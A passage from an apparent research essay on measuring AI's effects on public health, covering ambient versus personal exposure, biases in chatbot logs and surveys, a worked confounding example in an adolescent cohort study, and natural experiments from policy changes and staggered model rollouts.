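Comparing versions of a model is more practical. OpenAI estimates that a 2025 update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. This estimate measures the model's responses, not their effects on users. If a company released such an update to a random half of its users first, researchers could compare the health records of users in both halves who agreed to share them. Phang and colleagues argue that people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, which would probably limit such a study to volunteers.

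### Exposure without use

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to include people who never use a chatbot. It borrows from research on air pollution, which distinguishes ambient exposure, the amount of a pollutant in the shared air, from personal exposure, the amount a person breathes in. Personal exposure to AI is a person's deliberate use, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure comes from AI in the surroundings, such as a program that decides which patients an emergency department treats first. A patient who has never opened ChatGPT may wait longer because of that program.

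The distinction is similar to the one between a worker's own AI use and the average use in the firm, but ambient exposure is broader because it also includes AI that institutions use, which would affect people even if no individual used a chatbot. The two kinds can overlap. Someone who reads health advice in an algorithmically sorted news feed has chosen to read it without choosing how the feed is sorted.

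Parikh and colleagues object that chatbot logs leave out non-users, and compare relying on them to studying smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. Researchers with only such data could not compare smokers with non-smokers or study passive smoking. In a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose and 17% used AI for health. Logs of personal chatbot use would therefore leave out about 43% of adults.

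Adults who use AI differ from those who rarely or never do in ways that matter for health. Of people without a high-school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Less educated people also tend to have worse health, so AI users could look healthier than non-users even if AI had no effect on their health. Use of AI for health also varied by race and ethnicity, from about 30% of Black adults to 16% of white and 9% of Hispanic adults, although the groups in the survey were small.

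A survey that includes non-users can show what share of a population uses AI, but not how users would have fared without it. Parikh and colleagues know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes. They recommend adding questions about AI use to existing health surveys, which would cost little and would at least show whether users and non-users differ in health.

### Whether experiments miss population effects

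Parikh and colleagues argue that existing experiments on AI are inadequate for studying its long-term effects on a population, and compare them to studying diet by measuring a single meal. This is a fair criticism of an experiment that lasts ten minutes and uses an old model. Workplace evidence also gives some support to the worry that experimental conditions are artificial. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in their review that productivity gains were generally lower in natural experiments than in trials, which they take as a sign that AI is hard to fit into real workplaces.

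But the criticism combines several faults that need different remedies. Researchers can make a trial longer or repeat it with a newer model. They can add participants to study rare outcomes, because a group of 981 people would be expected to include only one or two like those in OpenAI's 0.15%. None of these changes helps with ambient exposure, such as AI that decides the order of treatment in every emergency department, because the control group is exposed too.

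A small trial can be better than the largest observational sources for some questions. The trial with 981 people gave better evidence on whether voice makes people emotional, because data from 399,000 conversations could not separate the effect of voice from differences between people who choose it and people who don't.

### Cohort studies and policy changes

As one remedy, Parikh and colleagues propose a cohort study, which follows the same people for years and records both their AI use and their health. Their example is a study of adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis of depression. Researchers would track chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app records, then see who became depressed. They would also record each adolescent's initial mental health, family circumstances, friendships and use of social media.

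The initial measurements are essential. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 adolescents already feel low, though not enough for a diagnosis. Half of them use a chatbot every day, compared with a fifth of the others. Over the year, 40% of the low group and 5% of the others become depressed, whether or not they use a chatbot. Depression then affects 18% of daily users and 10% of the rest, so the chatbot appears to nearly double the risk. The difference disappears if researchers compare only adolescents who started in the same mood. They could not make that comparison with a single survey at the end of the year.

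A cohort study can correct only for what researchers measure, and adolescents may start using a chatbot because of something the researchers didn't ask about, such as a break-up. The chatbot will probably change during the year. A cohort study also compares individuals, so by itself it covers only personal exposure.

To study ambient exposure, Parikh and colleagues suggest using policy changes, such as a new law or a platform's decision to alter its safety filters. If one state barred adolescents from companion chatbots and a similar state did not, researchers could compare how depression rates among all adolescents changed in the two states. Because the rates would cover users and non-users alike, the result would include any effect on non-users, and it would not matter who had chosen to use a chatbot.

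However, the effect becomes harder to detect. If daily use raises the risk of depression by 2 percentage points, and the law cuts daily use from 10% of adolescents to 5%, the overall rate falls by only 0.1 points. In a state with 500,000 adolescents and a depression rate of 8%, the number of cases would fall from 40,000 to 39,500. A change in the school calendar or in how doctors diagnose depression could easily hide that difference. Researchers would need to compare many places that changed their rules at different times, rather than a single pair of states.

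Researchers can compare towns with different levels of air pollution, but a company can change its AI model for users everywhere on the same day, leaving no unaffected place for comparison. Differences between national laws provide some variation, though countries with strict AI rules also differ from others in many other ways. Companies could help by releasing major changes in a few randomly chosen regions first and publishing the dates. Researchers could then compare health records for everyone in those regions with records from regions that did not yet have the changes.
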